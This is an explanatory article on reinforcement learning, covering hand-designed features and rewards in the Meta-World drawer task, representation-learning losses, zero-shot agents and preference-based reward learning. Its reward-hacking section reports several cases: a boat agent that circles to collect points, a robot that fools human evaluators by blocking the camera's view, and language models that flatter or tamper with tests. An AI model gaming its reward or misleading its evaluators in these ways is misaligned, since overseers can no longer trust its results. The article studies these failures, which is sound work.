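# Learning environment representations and reward models from human preferences in reinforcement learning

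## The two parts of a reinforcement learning agent that people write by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent receives some information about the environment and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, which is high when things have gone well. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. This learning runs without human help, but a person has usually written both the description of the environment that the agent works from and the rule that turns events into rewards.

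*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of fifty simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, one of which is opening a drawer. The state is the full situation at one moment, including the drawer's position, the angle of every joint in the arm and how fast each part is moving. An action is four numbers, three for the direction and distance the hand should move and one for the gripper. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over the possible actions in each state. An attempt ends after a fixed number of steps (500 in most of the benchmark's experiments), and the return is the sum of the rewards collected during the attempt.

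Most designers discount later rewards, so the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, which reduces the weight of a reward 100 steps away to about 37 percent. The agent's aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected return $J(\pi)$.

The standard formal version of this set-up is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A robot with a camera rarely observes the full state. One image does not show how fast the drawer is sliding, and the arm may hide the handle. The partially observable Markov decision process covers this case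 by adding observations, which are the information the agent receives about the state. Echchahed and Castro describe two common remedies in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025): give the agent the last few observations together, or give it a neural network with a memory that carries over from step to step.

### Writing the description

Meta-World's designers chose 39 numbers for the agent to observe, so it does not have to find a drawer in an image. The numbers follow the same layout in all fifty tasks. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark by McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, lists them.

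| How many numbers | What they hold |
|---|---|
| 3 | position of the robot's hand |
| 1 | how far open the gripper is |
| 3 | position of the first object (here, the drawer) |
| 4 | orientation of the first object |
| 7 | position and orientation of a second object, zero if there is none |
| 18 | all of the above, one step earlier |
| 3 | position of the goal |

These are features, quantities that a person picked because they seemed to matter. A simulator can report the drawer's position exactly, but on a real robot someone has to write software that works it out from a camera. The choice of features also limits what the agent can learn. A drawer and a cup fill both object slots, so the vector has no place for a second cup. It has no place for a lock on the drawer either. What matters also changes with the task. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, for which the colour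 of the buildings is irrelevant and the positions and speeds of other vehicles are essential. A program that surveyed architecture would need the colours and could ignore the vehicles. Echchahed and Castro add that a description with too much in it slows learning down, while one with too little keeps the agent from the best policy however long it trains. In their 2018 review, *State Representation Learning for Control*, Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues wrote that finding good features usually took considerable manual engineering.

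Designers can avoid choosing by keeping everything, either in a table with one row per state or as raw pixels. A table works for small problems, but dividing each of the 39 numbers into just ten levels gives $10^{39}$ rows, and what the agent learns about one row doesn't help it with any other. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, nearly all of which describe the tabletop, the wall and the light.

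A dense representation lies between these. It is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, with information spread over all of them. In a sparse representation, only a few entries are active at any time. The extreme case is a row in the table, read as a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Meta-World's vector is compact but not fully dense, since 14 of its 39 entries are always zero in the drawer task. A function called an encoder, usually a neural network, can produce a dense representation from images. The result is harder to interpret, because a designer can point to the three numbers that hold the drawer's position in the hand-written vector, while a learned dense vector may spread that position across all of its components.

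A dense reward is informative at every step, while a sparse reward comes only when the task is done. "Dense" has an unrelated meaning when applied to representations, so an agent can have a dense representation and a sparse reward, or the other way round.

### Writing the reward

The states, the actions and how actions lead from one state to another are part of the environment, but the reward function is not. Yu, Wan and colleagues stress in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the task designer has to craft it. For the drawer, the obvious rule is a reward of 1 when the drawer is open past some threshold and 0 otherwise. This is close to what the designer means, but it is nearly useless to an agent that starts by moving its arm at random, because the agent may make thousands of attempts without receiving a 1.

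So designers add guidance. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which has the robot open the drawer from camera images, uses a reward with two terms. The first is minus the distance between hand and drawer, so that reaching pays. The second switches on once the hand is within 0.08 units of the drawer, and is meant to climb to 1,000 as the drawer nears its goal:

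$$R = -\lVert h-p\rVert + \mathbb{1}[\lVert h-p\rVert<0.08]\cdot 1000\cdot e^{-\lVert p-g\rVert^2/0.01}$$

Here $h$, $p$ and $g$ are the positions of the hand, the drawer and the goal. The published formula is missing a minus sign in the exponent, so it gives a reward of 1,000 when the drawer is at its goal and about 54,600 when it is still 0.2 units short. Because of this one missing character, an agent trained on the published formula would learn to keep hold of the drawer and leave it where it was. The error is presumably a misprint that never reached the code.

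Writing a reward function is hard even when the designer makes no mistakes. McLean and colleagues report that Meta-World's original rewards were all adapted from a single function for picking up an object and placing it behind a wall. That function prescribed a sequence of movements (hand above the object, down, grip, lift, carry, lower), and the designers removed steps to fit other tasks. For some tasks, no amount of optimisation against the adapted reward produced a policy with a high success rate. The designers then wrote fifty mostly separate functions with three aims: a standard algorithm should be able to learn each task, the reward should not specify how to do the task, and all fifty rewards should have a similar scale. They found it difficult to meet all three aims perfectly, and ended with about 90 percent success on at least 45 of the fifty tasks.

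McLean and colleagues measured the difference by running the same algorithms with the old and new rewards, leaving the robot and tasks unchanged. On a group of ten tasks, a method called PaCo had a mean success rate of 26.2 percent with the old rewards and 73.6 percent with the new. MAML, a method for adapting quickly to unfamiliar tasks, did about equally well with either. But the effect is large enough that a comparison between two algorithms means little unless both used the same reward.

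### Reward hacking

A worse and less visible failure occurs when an agent learns to earn a high reward without doing what its designers intended. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the AI company OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players understand the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

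The learning algorithm worked well here. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, in *Specification gaming* (2020), trace the fault to the targets, which act as a shaping reward, a reward for steps toward the real goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that the agent gains reward when some measure of progress rises and loses the same amount when it falls. Driving in a circle then yields no net shaping reward. Rewarding only the final outcome does not remove the difficulty either. In another case they describe, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. A proper specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one and the two blocks to line up, but designers can easily forget conditions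 that no human would think of violating.

Researchers call this reward hacking: the agent optimises a proxy, the reward it was given, and does badly by the true reward, the one the designer really cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

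$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Here $J_1$ is the game score, $J_2$ is performance in the race, $\pi$ is finishing the course and $\pi'$ is circling the lagoon. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, hacking is impossible because the robot may neglect the kitchen but will never prefer a set of rooms that is worse overall. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2).

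Skalse and colleagues then proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one is indifferent between all policies or both rank all policies alike. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof shows only that some change of policy would raise one reward and lower the other, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability does not determine whether the agent's final policy does harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a rival definition that is closer to practice. It starts from a base policy and counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on what that policy does. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves the agent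 worse off than the base policy. This better matches the usual course of events, in which both rewards rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, lists padded answers, flattery and tampering with software tests among the forms that reward hacking now takes in language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the term covers several distinct mechanisms, and that exploiting a learned reward should not be counted in the same rate as rewriting the program that does the scoring.

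One common precaution is to stop the agent from moving too far from behaviour that people have already seen. The distance between the new policy and the old one is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the actions the new policy chooses, of the logarithm of each action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy pulls or pushes the drawer with equal probability and the new one pulls nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when the policies are identical and infinite if the new one does something the old one never did. It also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them in this example gives 0.51. Wang and colleagues explain that in the training of language models, the agent maximises the proxy reward minus a constant times its divergence from a reference model.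 This penalty keeps the agent nearer to behaviour on which the proxy was a fair guide, but it doesn't correct the proxy, and it restrains good departures as well as bad ones.

### Two proposals and the evidence they need

Both parts are hard to write, so researchers have proposed learning them. To learn the description, they train an encoder on a prediction task using raw experience, such as video of the arm moving about, without rewards or human labels. To learn the reward, they show a person pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers, usually by assuming that the choice depends on the difference in return (the Bradley–Terry model).

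*Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a sum in which height had a weight of 0.3 and backward sliding had a weight of 0.05. This reward also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one. The example shows that recognising a backflip can be much easier than defining one, although it covers only one trick and the people who built the method judged the results by eye.

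In the same work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved this behavior because they were comparing observations that did not show depth. The researchers fixed this case by drawing thick lines in the scene to make depth visible.

The case raises the question of what must be true of the environment and the person for both proposals to work. An encoder trained on video in which the drawer never moves has no chance to learn that it can move. A person who cannot see the back of the drawer cannot tell which behaviour leaves it undamaged, and so cannot prefer that behaviour. If the person gets tired, or judges behaviour differently from how the fitted model assumes, the agent will learn something other than what the person wants.

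No single kind of evidence can settle this. A proof covers every environment and person that satisfies its assumptions, but it cannot establish that a given camera or evaluator satisfies them. Controlled experiments can test that for particular tasks. In simulation, the program records facts such as whether a drawer is open, so researchers can compare what the agent learned with the true reward and change one thing at a time. Many of these experiments also use a program to answer the comparisons from the true reward, which removes human error and so makes it impossible to study. Studies of people can show how they choose between clips and whether they choose as the model assumes, but these studies need not involve an agent that optimises against the answers. Only systems in use combine real users, heavy optimisation and situations that no designer listed. But nobody has the true reward for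 these systems written down to check against, and when something goes wrong, the fault could lie with the encoder, the reward model or the person.

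## How a representation is learned without rewards

Designers train an encoder on a dataset of transitions $(o, a, o')$, each containing an observation, the agent's action and the next observation. The dataset has no rewards or labels, so they give the network a task whose answer is already in the data, such as predicting the next image. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network does this task, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. Afterwards, the designers often discard the predictions and keep the encoder.

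The choice of training task largely determines what the encoder keeps. Suppose a camera films the robot arm and the drawer in front of a window that overlooks a road. An agent needs the drawer's position to open it. The passing cars are exogenous noise, meaning change in the observations that the agent's actions do not affect. A good encoder would keep the drawer's position and discard the cars, but the data has no labels showing which is relevant.

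In the formulas below, $\phi(o)$ is the representation of observation $o$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of a vector's components. In most of the formulas, the encoder takes a single observation, which is enough only if each observation can come from just one state. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Botteghi, Poel and Brune, 2022) calls a decision process with this property a block Markov decision process. Under partial observability, the encoder takes a sequence of observations instead, and the losses are the same.

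### Reconstructing the observation

An autoencoder joins the encoder to a second network, the decoder $D$, which tries to rebuild the image from the representation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(\phi(o)) - o\rVert^2$$

The representation has far fewer numbers than the image, so the network cannot copy its input and has to compress it. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, also compresses data, using a linear projection that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A variational autoencoder outputs a normal distribution over representations instead of a single vector, and its loss adds the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard normal one. Some designers multiply this term by a constant above 1 to try to put separate factors, such as an object's colour and the arm's position, in separate components.

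The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a drawer handle might cover 36 pixels and a window 900. If both vary equally, the window counts 25 times as much as the handle. Botteghi and colleagues consider this the major flaw of reconstruction, because a background texture can be crucial for the loss yet irrelevant to the policy. The method therefore suits environments where the objects relevant to the task take up much of the image. It does not need actions, so it can learn from single photographs.

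### Predicting what follows an action

A dynamics model $T$ takes a representation and an action and predicts what comes next. The target can be the next image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(T(\phi(o),a)) - o'\rVert^2$$

To predict the next image well, the encoder has to keep whatever affects that image, including how fast the drawer is sliding and whether the gripper is holding it. But the loss still measures pixel error, so training also encourages the encoder to keep information about the traffic, because a car's present position helps predict where it will be in the next frame.

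Designers can avoid predicting pixels by using the next representation as the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(\phi(o),a) - \phi(o')\rVert^2$$

This approach needs no decoder, and the encoder can drop detail that does not help it predict its own future output. Designers often apply $T$ several times, feeding each prediction back in with the next action. Echchahed and Castro report that this captures longer-term dependencies.

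Both versions work best when the current representation and the action determine what happens next. If a drawer sometimes sticks and sometimes slides, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a half-open drawer, which never occurs. A model that outputs a probability distribution can avoid this. Predicting representations also creates a new problem, because the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target.

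### Telling real successors from random ones

Contrastive learning replaces prediction with recognition. The network receives an observation $o$, one matching observation $o^+$ (here its real successor) and $N$ others $o_i^-$ drawn at random from the dataset. It has to pick out the match. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\phi(o),\phi(o^+))}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\phi(o),\phi(o^+))}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(\phi(o),\phi(o_i^-))}}\right]$$

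where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two representations are, for example by their dot product. The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right answer. With three random observations and equal similarities, it is one quarter and the loss is 1.39. If the true successor's similarity is 3 higher than the others', the probability rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. An encoder that gives every observation the same representation can never do better than 1.39, so the loss penalises that outcome directly.

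The loss pushes the encoder to keep whatever separates a real successor from a random observation, and a simple cue may be enough. If the recordings come from different times of day, the encoder can do almost all of the task using the light through the window, while recording little about the drawer. Drawing the random observations from the same recording makes the task harder. Echchahed and Castro note that learning stalls when the negatives (the observations that do not match) are too easy and suffers when they are too hard, and that these methods need large batches of examples. The formula above also leaves out the action, so the encoder learns about control only indirectly, from which observations tend to follow others. Some designs add the actions to the input.

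Some contrastive methods do not use the timing of observations. CURL, a method from 2020, trains the encoder to match two differently altered copies of the same image. The encoder learns to ignore the alterations, but the matching gives it no information about what actions do.

### Self-prediction and collapse

Self-prediction computes the dynamics loss in representation space and uses no negative examples. The loss can therefore be minimized by collapse, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector $c$ and the dynamics model always predicts $c$. The error is then zero, but the representation contains no information.

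Robotics researchers used an older loss with the same fault. They reasoned that physical situations change gradually, so they penalised the distance between consecutive representations, $\lVert\phi(o')-\phi(o)\rVert^2$. Botteghi and colleagues point out that this loss is smallest when every representation is the zero vector. Collapse can also be partial, since the components may become copies of one another, leaving a vector of several hundred numbers with only as much information as a few.

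One remedy is a target network, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, written $\bar\phi$, that supplies the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(\phi(o),a) - \bar\phi(o')\rVert^2, \qquad \bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi + \tau\,\phi$$

Here $\tau$ is a small number such as 0.01. Each training step holds the target fixed (a "stop-gradient") and changes only $\phi$ and $T$, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. It has to match targets that still differ between observations, and the copy is updated towards the encoder afterwards.

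The constant solution still has zero loss, so a target network only makes training less likely to reach it. In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) prove that an idealised form of training never reaches it. They assume that the predictor is linear and always reaches its best fit before the encoder takes its next, infinitely small step. The covariance matrix of the representation, which measures how much each component varies and how the components vary together, then keeps its starting value, so an encoder that starts with varied components cannot end with constant ones. Real training uses finite steps and predictors that lag behind, so the theorem explains why the remedy can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

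Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that training an encoder with a stop-gradient and a slowly updated target only partly prevents its representations from collapsing. They measured the cosine similarity between the representations of randomly chosen states, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The representations did not become constant, but their similarity rose over training, which they call a mild form of collapse.

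Their remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises lack of variety:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top] - I \,\big\rVert_F^2$$

The expression inside the average is a table of products between components, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the subscript $F$ means that the penalty sums the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero when every component has an average square of 1 and every two different components have an average product of 0. Jajoo and colleagues also rescale each representation of $d$ components to length $\sqrt{d}$, so the representations cannot shrink towards zero. With two components, an encoder that always outputs $(\sqrt2, 0)$ has a penalty of 2. One that outputs $(\sqrt2,0)$ for half the states and $(0,\sqrt2)$ for the other half has a penalty of 0. Bagatella and colleagues add a term that penalises squared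 dot products between the representations of pairs of states and favours longer representations. On average, this term equals half of the penalty above minus a constant.

A regulariser of this kind enforces variety in the representation, whatever the source of that variety. A component that tracks the traffic satisfies it as well as one that tracks the drawer, so the prediction task still determines which is learned.

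### Recovering the action

An inverse model $G$ looks at two consecutive representations and predicts which action led from one to the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(\phi(o),\phi(o')) - a\rVert^2$$

This form suits continuous actions, such as the direction of the hand's movement. For a short list of possible actions, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that $G$ assigns to the correct action. The passing cars don't help predict whether the arm moved left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. Collapse also raises the loss, because two identical vectors contain no information about the action.

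Learning a representation by predicting the action taken between two observations assumes that actions visibly change the next observation and that the agent mostly needs to know about things it can move immediately. A fixed obstacle in a robot arm's path may matter a great deal to a policy without helping to identify the last action. The representation also depends heavily on how the data were collected. If the arm in the recordings always pulls when it is near a drawer handle, the network can predict the action from the first observation alone, without representing the drawer's movement. Some researchers predict the first action from two observations several steps apart, which makes longer-term effects relevant. Others add the forward and inverse losses together, which requires choosing their weights by hand.

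### From a representation to behaviour for a new reward

An ordinary encoder saves the agent from learning to see, but the agent still has to learn a policy for each reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to remove that step as well. It prepares policies in advance, so that the agent can act on a new reward without further training. The main route assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the representation's components:

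$$r(s) = \phi(s)\cdot z$$

The vector $z$ describes the task with one weight per component. Papers on these methods usually refer to states rather than observations because they assume that the agent sees the whole state.

Linearity makes the return easy to compute. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted sum of the representations that the agent can expect to pass through if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. These sums are the policy's successor features. The expected return, written $Q$, is then

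$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_{t+1})\cdot z\Big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot z$$

The successor features depend on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so the agent can learn them before anyone chooses a reward. It learns them using a recursion in which the current successor features equal the next state's representation plus $\gamma$ times the successor features from that state.

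When a reward arrives, someone supplies its value for a few states $s_i$, and linear regression finds the weights that fit best:

$$z = \Big(\sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i \phi(s_i)\,r(s_i)$$

Suppose a world has three states: the hand is away from the drawer, the hand is on the handle, or the drawer is open. Their representations are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The designer values these states at −1, 1 and 2 but gives the agent only the values for "away" and "open". The regression returns $z=(-1,2)$, which predicts a value of $-1+2=1$ for the handle state. This is correct, although the agent never received that value.

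Now suppose that only the open drawer has value, so "away" and the handle are worth 0 and "open" is worth 1. Regression on "away" and "open" alone gives $z=(0,1)$, which predicts a reward of 1 for the handle as well. An agent with this $z$ would have no reason to prefer opening the drawer to holding the handle. Adding the handle's true value of 0 leaves no exact solution, because $z_1$ (away), $z_2$ (open) and $z_1+z_2$ (handle) cannot equal 0, 1 and 0. The best fit is $z=(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. The table shows the result for an agent that starts on the handle, with $\gamma=0.9$.

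| Policy | Successor features | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull, then stay at the open drawer | (0, 10) | 6.7 | 10 |
| keep holding the handle | (10, 10) | 3.3 | 0 |
| let go and stay away | (10, 0) | −3.3 | 0 |

The estimates are wrong, but they still rank the best policy first. The method fails completely if "away" and "open" are worth 1 and the handle −1. The regression then returns $z=(0,0)$, so every policy has an estimated return of zero, although the true returns from the handle range from −10 to 10. More examples would not help, because two components cannot express this reward. A partly collapsed encoder has the same defect on a larger scale, which is why Jajoo and colleagues worry about even mild collapse.

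The example compares three policies, but a useful agent needs one for every $z$. It therefore trains a single network $\psi(s,a,z)$ that takes the task vector as an input, and each policy $\pi_z$ chooses the action with the highest $\psi(s,a,z)\cdot z$. During training, the agent draws many values of $z$ at random and practises on the rewards they define. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, call this "pseudo reward-free" because the agent optimises rewards, but generates them itself. When given a real task, the agent finds the matching $z$ with one regression and feeds it to the network to get the policy.

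An alternative keeps a finite list of policies and, in each state, takes the action that looks best under any of them. Di Ventura and colleagues show that its error depends partly on how close the new $z$ is to the $z$ of a policy on the list. The single network avoids that error but may generalise badly across all values of $z$. Both methods need a $\phi$, which can be learned with, for example, one of the losses described above, but features chosen for one purpose may not suit the other.

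Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features and the long-run predictions together. They start from the successor measure, which records how often a policy will visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. Let $m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+)$ be the density of these visits at state $s^+$ relative to the dataset. The method approximates it as a product of two networks:

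$$m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s^+)$$

The return is the average of $m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+)\,r(s^+)$ over states in the dataset. Since $F$ does not depend on $s^+$, it comes out of the average, leaving

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot \mathbb{E}[B(s^+)\,r(s^+)]$$

The agent computes $z$ as the average $\mathbb{E}[B(s)\,r(s)]$ instead of fitting a regression. Both methods give the same $z$ if the components of $B$ are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, which designers usually encourage with an extra loss.

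This method does not assume in advance that the reward is linear in chosen features. If the product matches the successor measure exactly, it can handle any bounded reward. In the three-state world, three components are enough, because $B$ can give each state its own component. A camera image can show far more states than a network has components, so in practice the product is inexact and the same difficulty appears as an error in the predicted visits. Di Ventura and colleagues compared the methods in a grid world of 104 states, small enough to calculate every error exactly, and found that the total errors were similar but came from different sources.

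### Data, further training and image augmentation

Every loss above is an average over a dataset, so what the encoder learns also depends on how the data is gathered. Some datasets come from an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states. Others come from agents practising a single task and contain few of the actions that a different task would need. Jajoo and colleagues used both kinds.

Narrow data are a particular problem for methods that learn through the recursion. To estimate what follows the next state, the network has to evaluate the action that $\pi_z$ would take there, and the dataset may contain no example of it. The data then don't constrain the network's estimate for that action, and because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions that the network overestimates. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward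 methods overvalue actions missing from the dataset, and that the problem grows as the dataset gets smaller and less varied. When he removed every leftward move from the data for a maze with two goals, the standard method reached neither goal, while a version that lowered the estimates for missing actions reached both.

Jeen also tested agents that receive noisy observations instead of full states. Noise in the input to $B$ makes $z$ inaccurate, so the agent misidentifies the task. The agent misidentifies its current state when the noise is in the input to $F$ and the policy. As a remedy, he proposed giving these networks a memory of earlier observations and actions.

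Once the encoder is trained, designers can freeze it or keep training it with the new reward. Freezing it takes less computation and protects it from a few misleading rewards, but the policy cannot recover any information the encoder has dropped. Further training can restore that information if the images contain it. Bagatella and colleagues tried both options on simulated robots seen through a camera, starting from policies they had already trained without rewards. With further training, the robots learned much faster than they did from scratch, and frozen encoders were often good enough. Jeen had less success with a related step, giving agents more data after their first training. Agents first trained on a small, poor dataset and then on a large, varied one did no better than agents trained on the large one from the start, so it may be better to discard a poorly trained agent and start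 again.

Image augmentation is distinct from representation learning, although the two are easy to confuse because both can make an agent less sensitive to irrelevant detail. Augmentation alters the training images, for example by cropping them slightly or changing their brightness, while the agent continues to learn from rewards. Some methods also penalise the agent if its estimate of the return changes when the image does. Echchahed and Castro stress that none of this directly gives the representation a structure. A person must also decide which changes are harmless. Shifting the colours is sensible for the drawer task, but it could ruin one in which the robot must stack a red block on a blue one. CURL combines the two techniques by using altered copies of an image as its matching pairs.

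### From autoencoders to the designs of 2025 and 2026

Early work trained autoencoders on camera images and passed the compressed code to a separate learner. Later work used representations in control through dynamics models, also called world models. Jajoo and colleagues distinguish three uses: an agent can plan with the model, practise inside it, or keep only the features it produces. Contrastive Predictive Coding brought InfoNCE into wide use in 2018. In 2020, BYOL showed that image encoders could learn without negative examples, and SPR extended the idea to agents by using an agent's actions to predict its representations several steps ahead.

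Methods for handling new rewards developed separately from self-prediction. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, which gives the expected number of future visits to each state. Barreto and colleagues extended it to features in 2017. The designs of 2025 and 2026 combine the two approaches: they learn features through self-prediction and model rewards as linear functions of those features.

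TD-JEPA makes the predictor itself learn successor features. "TD" stands for temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next step and the prediction made from there. "JEPA" stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a general name for networks that predict representations instead of raw data. The method has a state encoder $\phi$, which feeds the policy, and a task encoder $\eta$, which supplies the features for describing rewards. Its main loss is

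$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, T(\phi(s),a,z) - \bar\eta(s') - \gamma\,\bar T(\bar\phi(s'),a',z) \,\big\rVert^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi_z(s')$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies, which each training step treats as fixed. The target is the next state's task features plus the discounted prediction from that state, so $T$ learns the successor features of $\eta$ under policy $\pi_z$. A second loss swaps the roles of the two encoders and uses a separate predictor. The policy learns to choose actions that make $T(\phi(s),a,z)\cdot z$ large. Given a reward, the agent finds $z$ by regressing it on $\eta$, as in the drawer example.

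Bagatella and colleagues justify separate encoders with the example of a robot that moves around a building. Its controller needs joint angles and speeds, but its tasks may depend only on the layout of the rooms. One shared encoder did reasonably well in their tests, though separate encoders did better more often than not. The larger change from earlier designs is learning the features and successor features together, which Di Ventura and colleagues credit with narrowing the gap between them.

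Regularised latent dynamics prediction, the method of Jajoo and colleagues, is designed to keep the stages separate. It encodes a state, uses a dynamics model to predict the representations that follow from the recorded actions, over five steps in most of the experiments, and compares these predictions with the target network's representations of the states that actually followed. It adds the variety penalty described above, with a weight the designer sets. In their tests, even a weight of 0.01 produced better policies than no penalty. The method then freezes the encoder, and the agent learns successor features and policies using its representations.

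The argument for this separation is that the encoder in regularised latent dynamics prediction learns only from actions recorded in the dataset. TD-JEPA's loss contains $a'$, the action that the policy would take next, so its encoder learns partly from guesses about actions that may be missing from the dataset. The later stage of regularised latent dynamics prediction still relies on such guesses, because it uses the same kind of recursion as other methods. On narrow datasets, Jajoo and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and Bagatella and colleagues do the same for TD-JEPA.

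## How a reward model is fitted to human comparisons

A zero-shot agent can produce a policy as soon as it has a reward, but someone still has to specify that reward by assigning numbers to states. People find this hard to do consistently, so the alternative is to fit a reward model to their comparisons.

### Work before 2017

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), an earlier system, used numerical feedback rather than comparisons. A person watched an agent play Tetris and sent it positive or negative signals. The agent learned to predict these signals and chose the action with the highest prediction. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it reached that level about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. In the experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a training session took about 15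 minutes. But the agent considered only the next signal, so the trainer had to know which moves would help later.

In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced numerical values with rankings. Their program tried each action in a state, followed the current policy to the end, and ranked the actions by the results. Rankings are attractive in fields such as medicine, where they spare the designer from assigning a number to a patient's death. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues call such a number fairly arbitrary in *Programming by Feedback* (2014), and say its effect on the best policy is hard to investigate except by trial and error. However, no person ranked the actions in the 2011 work. The method relied on a reward that was already known, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference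 Queries*.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) added an expert to the learning loop. The method was for robot swarms, where people know how the whole swarm should behave but not what reward a single robot should get. The robot shows the expert a complete run, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert values. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a rule for choosing which run to show next. APRIL groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and gives each cluster a weight. The value of a run is the weighted sum of the shares of time spent in each cluster. If a run spends 30 percent of its time in a drawer-handle cluster with a weight of 2, and the rest in a cluster with a weight of 0, its value is 0.6.

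APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. The tests included the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, and a simulated cancer treatment in which the agent chose drug doses. Both tasks have only two state variables, and a program stood in for the expert. In the treatment task, the program chose the run with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months.

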